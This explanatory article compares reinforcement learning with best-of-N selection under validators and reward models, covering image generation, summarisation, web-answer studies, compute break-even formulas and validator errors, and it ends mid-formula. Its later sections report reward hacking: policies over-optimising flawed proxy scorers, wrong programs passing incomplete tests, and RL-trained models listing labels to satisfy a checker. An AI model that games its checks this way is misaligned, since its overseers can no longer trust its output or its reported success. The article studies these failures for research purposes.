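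A practical validator can match RL when the check is easy. Bhatnagar tested a version of Stable Diffusion that had been trained with RL to write requested words in an image. The validator was a text-recognition program that was given the target text. One image from the RL-trained model was worth 5.6 validated samples. The text-recognition program resembles an exact checker because the user's request already contains the answer.

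### Prompts that ask for a position

The average gap combines two very different results. About a fifth of the prompts, 79 of the 398, ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, people put best-of-16 behind one RL image by 36.7 points, and by 39.2 in the repeat. On the other 319, they put best-of-16 ahead by 2.2 and 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The overall gap of 5.5 points is the weighted average:

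0.198 × (−36.7) + 0.802 × 2.2 ≈ −5.5

So the mix of prompts largely determines the result. The gap would have been about 17 points if half of the prompts had asked for a position, and zero if none had.

In another check, people replaced the validator and looked through up to eight images from the base model for a correct one. When the prompt didn't specify a position, three images were enough to match one image from the RL-trained model. When it did, people found a correct image among the eight for 52% of the prompts, while one image from the RL-trained model was correct for 92%. Over all prompts, the two methods tied at 79.1%.

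The tie is less certain than the result on positions. One labeller saw the base images for a prompt in a row, while the RL images appeared among images for other prompts. This may have made the labellers more generous to the base model, which would have narrowed the gap on positions too.

Positions are hard for the base model because it usually draws the wrong layout, and RL seems to act mainly on layout. For 33 prompts on which RL had helped a lot, Bhatnagar had one model begin the image and the other finish it. The images kept 89% of RL's gain when the RL model did only the first 8 of the 40 steps, which set the coarse layout, but only 30% when it did just the last 32.

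Ideally, RL with a right-or-wrong reward multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt. Here, the average factor was about six. Applied to every prompt, that factor would have given the RL model 61.5% accuracy, but the model reached 68.0%, and chance explains less than a third of the variation between prompts. RL helped more on prompts where the base model was weak.

### Why the judges erred in opposite directions

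For the images in the first human check, RL's lead was about twice as large when scored by the detector judge as when scored by people, and it disappeared when scored by the vision-language judge. Multiplying each judge's error rates by the share of right and wrong images shows where these totals come from. The figures are percentages of all 398 prompts.

| Images | Best-of-16 | One RL image |
|---|---|---|
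| Correct according to people | 70 | 76 |
| Correct and passed by the vision-language judge | 67 | 72 |
| Wrong but passed by the vision-language judge | 10 | 5 |
| Correct and passed by the detector judge | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong but passed by the detector judge | 4 | 2 |

The vision-language judge recognised correct images equally well from both models, but it tended to miss the same faults as the validator, so it passed about twice as many wrong images from best-of-16 as from the RL-trained model. This brought both totals to 77%. Two other vision-language judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, passed the wrong images in the same way.

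The detector judge passed few wrong images but missed many correct ones from best-of-16. Most of this bias towards RL came from prompts about colours, where the judge recognised correct RL images about 21 points more often than correct best-of-16 images. On other prompts the difference was about 5 points. The judge used the same colour classifier as the RL reward, so training had favoured images that this classifier accepts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bias remained with a colour classifier from another source. Object size doesn't explain the bias, because larger objects are easier to detect and the RL model drew smaller ones on average.

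The planned test required both judges to pass an image. This kept out most wrong images but carried over the detector's bias against best-of-16, which helps explain why the planned test showed a larger gap than people saw.

### Prompts that only one model solves

An exchange rate assumes that the base model can catch up with enough samples. To test this, Bhatnagar drew up to 128 images per prompt from each model, and a person checked every prompt that only one of them seemed to solve. Both models solved 362 of the 398 prompts and neither solved 13. The RL model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3. A second labeller then checked the same images, and once the two labellers had agreed on rules for disputed colours and counts, the RL model alone solved 20 prompts and the base model alone solved 5.

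The base model then made 1,024 attempts at each of the 20 prompts and solved ten of the prompts. Eight of the ten it still couldn't solve combine a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The person looked only at images that the automatic judges had passed, so the base model may have solved a few more.

This differs from many pass@k studies of language models, where RL solved few or no problems that the base model never solved. But it doesn't show that the ten images are impossible for the base model. If each attempt has a one in 5,000 chance of success, a run of 1,024 attempts will fail about four times in five, so the base model would still be of little practical use to someone who wants one of these images.

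### When RL pays for itself

RL has a large cost once, while a validator adds a cost to every answer. Let T be the cost of RL training, g the cost of generating one answer and v the cost of checking it. Best-of-N costs N × (g + v) per question, and one RL answer costs g. The RL model therefore saves (N − 1) × g + N × v on each question, and it has paid for its training after

T / ((N − 1) × g + N × v) answers

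Suppose N = 16, g = 1, v = 0.25 and T = 1,000,000. RL then saves 15 + 4 = 19 units per question and breaks even after about 52,600 answers. That would take more than seven weeks for a service that answers a thousand questions a day, and a little over an hour for one that answers a million a day.

In the image study, v is almost zero because the validator takes only 0.04 seconds per image. Bhatnagar's break-even point of about 134,000 prompts per 1,000 processor-hours of training therefore depends almost entirely on the processor time needed to generate images. According to the owner of the Flow-GRPO code, training this model took about 2,000 hours, which raises the break-even point to about 267,000 prompts. A newer method reportedly reaches the same GenEval score after about 90 hours on faster processors, which would lower the break-even point to about 36,000 prompts, even if each of those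 hours counts as three.

Small language models can take far less compute to train. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, ran RL for mathematics on four A100 processors for three hours, or 12 processor-hours. If generating an answer took one processor-second and checking it took a quarter of that, training the model and then sampling one answer per question would use less total compute than best-of-16 after about 2,300 questions.

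The formula compares compute and does not account for accuracy. If best-of-16 is less accurate than one RL answer, as it was over all the image prompts, RL is better on both measures after the break-even point. N should be smaller if fewer samples are enough. For prompts that did not specify a position, a perfect validator needed about four images from the base model. At four images per prompt, the same 1,000 hours of training would break even after about 665,000 prompts.

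RL can also change how much compute an answer takes. The RL version of Stable Diffusion takes exactly as long per image as the base model, but developers often use RL to teach language models to write longer reasoning. If an RL answer takes r units of compute, the saving per question becomes N × (g + v) − r. In the example above, RL answers five times as long as base answers move the break-even point from 52,600 questions to about 66,700. If they are twenty times as long, the saving is zero and never recovers the compute used for RL training.

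The validator may need training too. If RL doesn't need the validator, for example because its reward comes from an answer key, T in the formula should be the cost of RL minus the cost of training the validator. If RL uses that validator as its source of reward, both options include the cost of training it, so T stays the same.

### More samples or more checks

A validator that writes out its checks makes v much larger. In the cost formula of Singhi and colleagues, v equals λV, the number of checks per solution times their relative length. With the values from the example, N = 16, g = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the break-even point depends heavily on how the system checks:

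| Checking method | v | Answers until RL breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no validator | 0 | 66,700 |
| The example above | 0.25 | 52,600 |
| One written check, twice as long as a solution | 2 | 21,300 |
| 32 such checks per solution | 64 | 960 |

Users therefore have to decide whether to spend extra computation on checks or on more samples. Singhi and colleagues compared the two using the same total computation and found that a majority vote beat written checks at low compute budgets for every model they tried. The table below shows how much extra computation written checks needed, as a multiple of what the vote used. The smaller models were trained as validators, while the two larger ones were only prompted to validate.

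| Model and test | To match the vote | To beat its best result | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The pattern isn't limited to base models, since it also held for QwQ-32B, which had already gone through RL. Checks were most valuable for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME 2024, whose problems were much harder than those the validator had trained on. A trained validator also needed up to 16 times less computation than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

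For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. A system with ten times the budget should therefore write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

Singhi and colleagues didn't compare these budgets with the computation needed to train the same model by RL. But if written checks help on a task only when each question gets hundreds of times the computation of a single answer, even a large RL run could soon save more computation than it used, provided that the trained model reaches the same accuracy. For a model that answers only a few hundred such questions, the checks would still use less computation overall.

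## Which does better when quality is a matter of judgement?

Summaries, long answers and research plans have no answer key, so RL and validators both rely on a model that predicts what people or experts would prefer. In two OpenAI studies from 2020 and 2021, picking among samples did as well as RL or better. RL did better in a Stanford study from 2023, and newer work suggests that it can bring large gains on such tasks if experts keep correcting the grader during training.

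### Learning to score from comparisons

Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

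A validator that judges quality can't be as reliable as an answer key, because people disagree about which answer is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare summaries of forum posts. The researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, and the labellers they hired agreed with them on 77%.

The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three quarters of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave it the higher score less than two thirds of the time. Because of this bias, best-of-N and RL would both produce summaries that are longer than people want.

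For these tasks, researchers report a preference rate, which is how often people prefer one system's answers to another's. Pass@k has no clear meaning here, because there is no test for whether an answer is correct.

### Summaries of forum posts

Stiennon and colleagues started from models trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts, then ran RL on them with PPO and a KL penalty. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RL model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time. An imitation-trained model ten times as large reached 43%.

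The researchers also used their reward models for best-of-N, with up to 2,048 samples per post from the smaller imitation-trained model. Drawing more samples raises the average score of the chosen summaries, and weakening the KL penalty does the same for RL. Within the range they tested, quality depended mostly on this score, since labellers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality when their average scores were the same.

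Stiennon and colleagues don't give the preference rates behind this finding. The data for a later reward model includes 752 comparisons of best-of-8 with an RL policy, 218 of best-of-64 with another and 216 of best-of-512 with a third. If the finding rests on these, there could still be a modest difference between the two methods, because a rate near 50% from 216 comparisons has a margin of error of almost 7 points.

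At equal scores, the RL policy, trained with PPO, had a larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-N did. The ideal RL policy would never have a larger divergence than best-of-N at the same score, so some of the changes PPO made did not improve the score.

RL also took a lot of computation. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 days of processor time. If writing and scoring one summary took one processor-second, RL would use less total processor time than best-of-64 only after about 440,000 summaries. Both methods also needed the reward model, whose training data took labellers thousands of hours to produce.

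### Long answers written from web pages

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) makes a more direct comparison. The researchers gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and had it answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model searched, opened pages, saved quotations and wrote a paragraph-length answer with references. The researchers first trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations of the task. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers, trained a reward model on 16,000 of them and kept the rest for evaluation.

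Best-of-64 and RL were each applied to the 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations, with the same reward model. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time, and the RL model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time.

Under the scoring formula, selection's 68% preference rate corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points and RL's 58% rate to a lead of 0.32, so selection gained more than twice as much. If people's preferences follow the formula, they would choose a best-of-64 answer over an RL answer about 61% of the time.

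RL also moved the model further from its starting point, yet produced a smaller gain. Nakano and colleagues stopped RL training at a divergence of about 12 nats, while best-of-64 can't exceed 3.2 nats.

But even with best-of-64, people preferred the chosen answer to a fresh sample only 68% of the time, while the reward model scores it higher 98% of the time. Some of the gap is noise, as two labellers agreed on only 73% of comparisons. The rest comes from the reward model rating answers differently from people.

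Nakano and colleagues also tuned the starting model, choosing its sampling temperature and length of training partly by asking people to judge the results. This alone removed much of the lead RL had first seemed to have. On tasks with exact answers, low-temperature sampling likewise accounted for part of RL's apparent gain.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar DeepMind system that supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation. The system fetches several documents from Google Search, and its 280-billion-parameter policy writes at least one answer from each. A reward model trained on people's preferences then picks the answer to show. It therefore also chooses between sources, which isn't possible with a single answer based on one document.

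People rated GopherCite's answers as plausible and properly supported on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined the questions where its answers got the lowest reward model scores, just under a third of the total, these rates rose to 90% and 80%. This benefit doesn't require many samples, since a developer could also use the scores to withhold an RL model's low-scoring answers.

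The GopherCite policy had gone through RL, so these figures don't separate the two methods. Menick and colleagues do say they agree with the WebGPT results, in which RL added little over supervised training when a reward model picked from each model's answers.

They also found that a quotation can support a false claim, and that their system sometimes chose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. The people who rated its answers judged whether the quotation supported the claim, not whether the source was right. A reward model trained on those ratings will miss the same errors, whether it is used to pick answers or to train the policy.

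### Why selection did so well

Web browsing probably favours selection. A search can fail because the query was bad or the page unhelpful, and the model often can't know this in advance. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more pages and judge what it found afterwards, which Nakano and colleagues offer as one possible explanation. An RL model that answers once has to choose good queries and pages in its only attempt.

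They also point to the reward model's training data. Most of the answers in it came from the demonstration-trained model or from best-of-N, so the reward model had already seen the kind of answer it would have to judge during selection. RL makes new kinds of answer common, and some of them may get high scores that people would disagree with. RL also has many settings to get right, while best-of-N has only the number of samples.

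Best-of-N also limits how far the output distribution can diverge from the original model's, to less than 6.7 nats even with 2,048 samples. Stiennon and colleagues trained one RL policy to a divergence of 250 nats to study the effects of optimizing the score too far. Best-of-N would need around 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach that divergence. A badly tuned RL run can therefore exploit a flawed reward model much more than best-of-N can, though a well-tuned run can stop early.

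### A comparison that RL won

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on ordinary requests, such as explaining the causes of the Great Depression or listing skills for a software engineer's profile. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with answers to make the base model. They then trained a reward model on preferences between answers to another 10,000 instructions.

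The test had 805 instructions, and judges compared each answer with one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Human judges preferred the base model's answers 44% of the time and the PPO model's 55%. Each rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Best-of-N, which used 1,024 samples by default, did better than every other method except PPO.

People therefore judged one answer from the RL model to be better than the answer chosen from 1,024 samples. Choosing from fewer samples might have matched the RL model, because 1,024 may be past the point where more samples make the chosen answer worse. Cobbe and colleagues found that this happened beyond 400 samples.

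These rates aren't directly comparable with WebGPT's because the opponents were different, but the scoring formula allows a rough conversion. Going from 44% to 55% against Davinci003 is a gain of 0.44 points, which corresponds to a 61% preference rate over the base model. RL reached 58% in WebGPT, so its gain was similar in both studies. The difference between the studies seems to come mostly from selection, which reached 68% in WebGPT and less than 61% in AlpacaFarm. This fits the explanation that browsing gives selection more to choose from, although the studies also differed in their models, labellers and amount of preference data.

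Which method does better may also depend on the kind of preference. Lambert argues that RL from human preferences mostly changes a model's style, such as its tone and layout. A good style usually belongs in every answer. If only one sample in 50 has it, best-of-N has to search for it on every request, whereas RL can train the model to produce it by default.

Dubois and colleagues also ran the comparison with simulated judges, made by prompting language models in 13 ways. These judges preferred the base model 37% of the time and PPO 47%. The improvement was almost the same as with human judges, though both rates were lower. Across all methods, the simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.98. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people on 65% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other.

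But agreeing with people wasn't enough to make GPT-4 a good substitute for them in training. Its choices were too consistent, so reward over-optimisation didn't look the way it does with human data. Dubois and colleagues fixed this by using the varied judges and reversing a quarter of their choices at random. A simulated comparison of RL and best-of-N could therefore be misleading if the simulated people are too consistent.

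### Training with a grader that keeps learning

People can compare two short summaries quickly, but judging a research plan may require an expert, and experts have little time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how much RL can achieve when expert judgements are scarce. They used a stronger language model as the expert, which let them measure what unlimited expert feedback would have achieved.

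The comparison used two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer and then scored it out of 100. The tests covered 150 story prompts and 60 research proposals.

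To find the achievable gain, Ye and Benton used the expert's own scores as the reward. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Further training made the outputs too alike, so they stopped the runs by hand. They then measured what percentage of that gain each cheaper method reached. This percentage differs from the gap recovered in best-of-N studies because its upper limit comes from an RL run rather than a perfect choice among samples.

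| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B (%) | Research plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the policy's prompt from expert feedback | 0 | 25 |
| RL with a weak grader | 8 | 39 |
| RL with a grader guided by updated scoring rubrics | up to 35 | about 35 |
| RL with a repeatedly fine-tuned grader, less expert feedback | about 80 | 100 |
| RL with a repeatedly fine-tuned grader, more expert feedback | 100 | 100 |

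The weak grader was the same model as the policy, prompted with the expert's grading instructions. Training with it gained about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans. Even these figures overstate what a developer without the expert could expect, because Ye and Benton used the expert to find the checkpoint just before quality began to fall.

Prompt rewriting, like a validator, leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but it doesn't choose among answers. An optimiser that rewrote the instructions using hundreds to thousands of expert critiques did not improve the stories, and on research plans it did worse than RL with the weak grader. Ye and Benton conclude that the best performance requires changing the weights. Their evidence supports this over prompt rewriting, but not over selection, because they did not test best-of-N.

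Fine-tuning the grader worked much better. Ye and Benton had the expert critique and score a batch of answers from the base model, and trained the grader to reproduce those critiques and scores. They ran RL against the grader for a few hundred steps. They then had the expert judge new answers from the updated policy, trained the grader on those judgements, and continued RL. In the version for stories that needed the fewest expert grades, the expert graded 3,000 answers at the start and 1,500 at each update.

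When Ye and Benton trained a grader on only the expert's numerical scores, without the written critiques, quality started to fall within 200 steps after every update, even though this grader had as much data as the most thorough version. A grader trained on only the critiques did as well as one trained on both, given the same amount of data.

Another experiment helps to explain why RL needed the updates. Ye and Benton took graders from different rounds and used each to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. Near the start of training, all the graders agreed with the expert about equally well. But only the graders trained on stories written during RL, as well as the base model's stories, produced the full gain in the new policy.

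Best-of-N always judges answers from the base model, so the first grader might have been good enough for it. Nakano and colleagues suspected the same advantage in WebGPT. Selection would then need less expert time, though it might not be as good.

### What best-of-N might have achieved

How much selection could help depends on how much one model's answers vary in quality. If scores for the same prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect validator choosing among 16 answers would match the full gain only if the standard deviation were 22 points for stories and 10 points for research plans. If the validator's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the expert's, both figures would double.

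A standard deviation of 22 points on a 100-point scale seems unlikely among stories by one model on one topic, so RL with a well-trained grader would probably beat best-of-16 on stories. The outcome for research plans is less clear. A perfect validator could match the gains from RL with the weak grader if the standard deviation were only 2 points for stories and 4 for plans.

The size of the full gain is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.1, the expert that supplied the rewards, also graded the results, so some of the 39 points may reflect writing habits it scores highly rather than better stories. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for human experts, and they ran each method only once or twice.

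The expert time required is easier to estimate. Training on the expert's own scores took roughly 150,000 grades for the stories, and the most efficient fine-tuned grader needed about 7,500 to reach 80% of the gain. An expert who graded 16 samples for every request would give 7,500 grades in about 470 requests, and 150,000 in about 9,400. Using the expert directly as the validator therefore saves expert time only when there are few requests. When there are more, a developer could train a validator on the first 3,000 grades and use it to pick samples, which would need no more of the expert's time as long as the requests stayed similar.

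## What happens when the validator makes mistakes?

A validator can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. If it accepts wrong answers, more sampling can raise accuracy only up to a limit, and if it gives graded scores, more sampling can even lower accuracy. The same mistakes can do more harm in reinforcement learning, because training can teach the policy to produce the wrong answers that the validator accepts.

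### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose a system draws answers until the validator accepts one. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, t the share of correct answers that the validator accepts (the true-positive rate) and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). Each attempt yields an accepted correct answer with probability p × t and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p) × f. Dividing the two gives

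odds that the accepted answer is correct = p / (1 − p) × t / f

If the validator accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.2), it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5. A model that is right 30% of the time then reaches 66%, and one that is right 2% of the time reaches 8%. On average, the system needs only 2.4 attempts to get an accepted answer in the first case and 4.7 in the second. Allowing more attempts doesn't improve accuracy, because every new attempt has the same odds.

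For the weaker model to reach 90%, the validator would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 500. Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling, unless f is zero. A proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so rejecting some correct ones only means the system needs more attempts. A second validator with the same error rates would raise the 30% model's ceiling from 66% to 90% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Running the same unit tests twice would not raise the ceiling, because the second run would repeat the first one's mistakes.

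RL with a KL penalty has the same ceiling in the ideal case. If the reward is 1 for every accepted answer, the ideal solution multiplies each accepted answer's probability by the same factor, so 66% of accepted answers are still correct. Weakening the penalty raises the 30% model's accuracy toward 66% but never above it. In real training runs, accuracy can be higher or lower than in this ideal case.

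### Weak models and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on short programming tasks. Their validator was the unit tests that come with HumanEval or MBPP, a similar benchmark. They counted a program as correct only if it also passed the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The validator therefore never rejected a correct program, so its only mistakes were accepting wrong ones.

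The lower a model's accuracy with one attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. Likewise, if one answer from the RL-trained model is correct more often than an accepted answer from the base model, no number of samples from the base model can match the RL-trained model's accuracy with that validator.

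The odds formula predicts part of this pattern, since a lower p gives a lower ceiling even when f stays the same. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

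They then added a penalty for each accepted wrong program, since a hidden bug can do more damage than having no program. A correct program earned 1 point, and a task with no accepted program earned 0. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when they ignored the computation used. With that penalty, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct.

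Limiting attempts helps because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 2% of the time on the rest, and uses the validator from the first example. Its accepted answers are right 87% of the time on the easy questions and 8% on the hard ones. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average score per question is 0.14 with one attempt, 0.16 with up to two, 0.14 with up to three, and −0.04 with no limit. The system accepts an answer to most easy questions early, so later attempts go mainly to hard questions, where it mostly accepts wrong answers.

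The best limit varied a lot between models when the penalty for a wrong program was small, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for this. People wrote the tests in their study, but for an ordinary request, a model would often have to write them, and its tests might also reject correct programs.

### Seven validators of different strength

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the validator's strength directly. They used Qwen3-8B and 28 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench that the model solved at least once in 512 attempts, but in fewer than 70% of them. The weakest validator accepted every program. Three others used small sets of tests chosen to reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs. The rest used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests or both. The full set of public and private tests also determined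 which programs counted as correct.

Each method was scored by the share of its accepted programs that were correct. Three methods left the weights unchanged: filtering the model's programs with the validator, filtering them and taking a majority vote on what the programs do, and rewriting the prompt in response to the validator's verdicts. All three did worse as the validator got weaker. Drawing more programs for filtering helped mainly when the validator was strong.

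The table shows how much a partial validator can help here if it accepts every correct program. The results are averages over the 28 problems, calculated by applying the odds formula to the base model's success rate on each one.

| Wrong programs rejected | Average ceiling with resampling (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 25% | 31 |
| 50% | 37 |
| 75% | 47 |

Even a validator that catches three quarters of the wrong programs leaves more than half of the accepted ones wrong on average, because wrong programs are so common on problems this hard.

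### When more samples lower accuracy

When a system stops at the first answer the validator accepts, its accuracy levels off. Best-of-N keeps searching for a higher-scoring answer, so its accuracy can peak and then fall, as Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, trace the fall to the highest scores on each side. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. With few samples, correct answers tend to win if their average score is higher. With many samples, the maximum depends mostly on how widely the scores spread, so wrong answers eventually win if their scores vary more. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest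 correct one at roughly

N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the turning point comes at about 260 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, it comes at about 7. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the turning point, not the exact best N.

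Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They took 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming, and scored them with six highly ranked reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy fell as N grew, while pass@N kept rising.

### Best-of-N and RL against a flawed scorer

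Measuring over-optimisation with people as judges would take a huge number of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

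With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies. α describes the initial benefit of moving away from the starting model, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For RL, the gain disappears at 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks.

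If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N, the gain peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and disappears at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million. Best-of-N loses its gains slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and the fitted curve then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

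RL moved much further from the starting model to achieve the same gain, as in the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly the two methods have optimised.

Comparing RL and best-of-N at equal proxy scores is more informative. RL had a lower gold score at first, but its gold score peaked higher. A developer who stopped training near that peak would therefore have got better results than best-of-N gave at its own peak. Without the gold model, the developer would need another trusted measure to find the peak.

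Adding a KL penalty to RL made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would, but didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Larger proxies and more preference data helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance.

### Why the true score falls

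Random noise in a proxy can't explain the fall. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the true score rises less than the proxy's score, but it still rises.

The true score falls only if the proxy becomes less reliable on the outputs that optimisation favours. For example, a proxy may reward length, as Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did, even after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind caused most of the fall.

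Retraining the proxy on the policy's new answers should reduce such errors. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, splitting a distance d into k rounds of RL, each with a new proxy, adds β × d × log k to the gain. At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, four rounds would give 2.4 times that gain. This is a prediction from the fitted curve, but it agrees with Ye and Benton's finding that RL on stories needed a repeatedly updated grader.

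The exact shape of the curves is less certain than the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits methods such as DPO, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. The gold model also had the same architecture as the proxies, and its mistakes may differ from people's.

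### Safer ways to select

The simplest remedy for best-of-N is to use a smaller N, which a developer can choose using questions with known answers. According to Yano and colleagues, HedgeTune, a method of this type from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), uses such validation data to tune its settings for each dataset.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop sampling that needs no known answers. After at least 32 samples, the system fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average belongs to the correct answers. It stops sampling if the other distribution is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. They tested the rule mainly on the reward model with which accuracy fell most often. Where accuracy fell with N, the rule outperformed ordinary best-of-N with far fewer samples.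 It did not improve accuracy where more samples still helped, and it can't work as intended if wrong answers have the higher average score.

The best N also depends on coverage, the chance that the base model's answer is correct. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses over-optimisation as a trade-off between the gains from more samples and the harm from errors in the reward model. Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, prove a guarantee for a simple case in which a trained validator gives each answer a yes or a no. The guarantee amounts to adding up two risks:

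chance of failure ≤ (1 − p)^N + N × e

p is the coverage and e is the validator's error rate on the base model's answers. The first term is the chance that none of the N answers is correct, and the second is an upper limit on the chance that the validator misjudges any of them. With p = 30% and e = 1%, the best N is 10, and the system fails at most 13% of the time. With the same validator and p = 5%, the best N is 32, and the system fails at most 51% of the time. These are worst cases, but they show why a validator that works well on easy questions may help little on hard ones.

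Another remedy is pessimism, which means discounting a high score when there is reason to doubt it. Montgomery and colleagues used a simple form of this, penalising answers that few attempts agreed on. Yano and colleagues cite *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that pessimism is necessary when extremely high scores are fairly common, but that taking the highest score works when they are rare. They add, from their own analysis, that extreme scores do no harm if most of them belong to correct answers, so a method based only on the overall distribution of scores may be too cautious.

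### How RL can spread an error

Best-of-N can make an error at most N times as likely, so if the base model exploits a gap in the tests once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 returns that exploit at most 1.6% of the time. RL has no such limit, because each time the exploit passes the tests during training, the update makes it more likely. The policy also uses the same weights for every prompt, so an exploit learned on one question can spread to others, including ones the base model would have answered correctly.

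*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a case in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After RL, the models often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule. The checker accepted this because it tested only whether the answer gave the right labels.

An accepted error doesn't always take over, and Moya and colleagues work out when its share grows. They assume that the validator accepts every correct answer and that training has no KL penalty and follows the exact average reward. Let q be the share of errors among accepted answers. This share grows when

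leakage + q × D > 0

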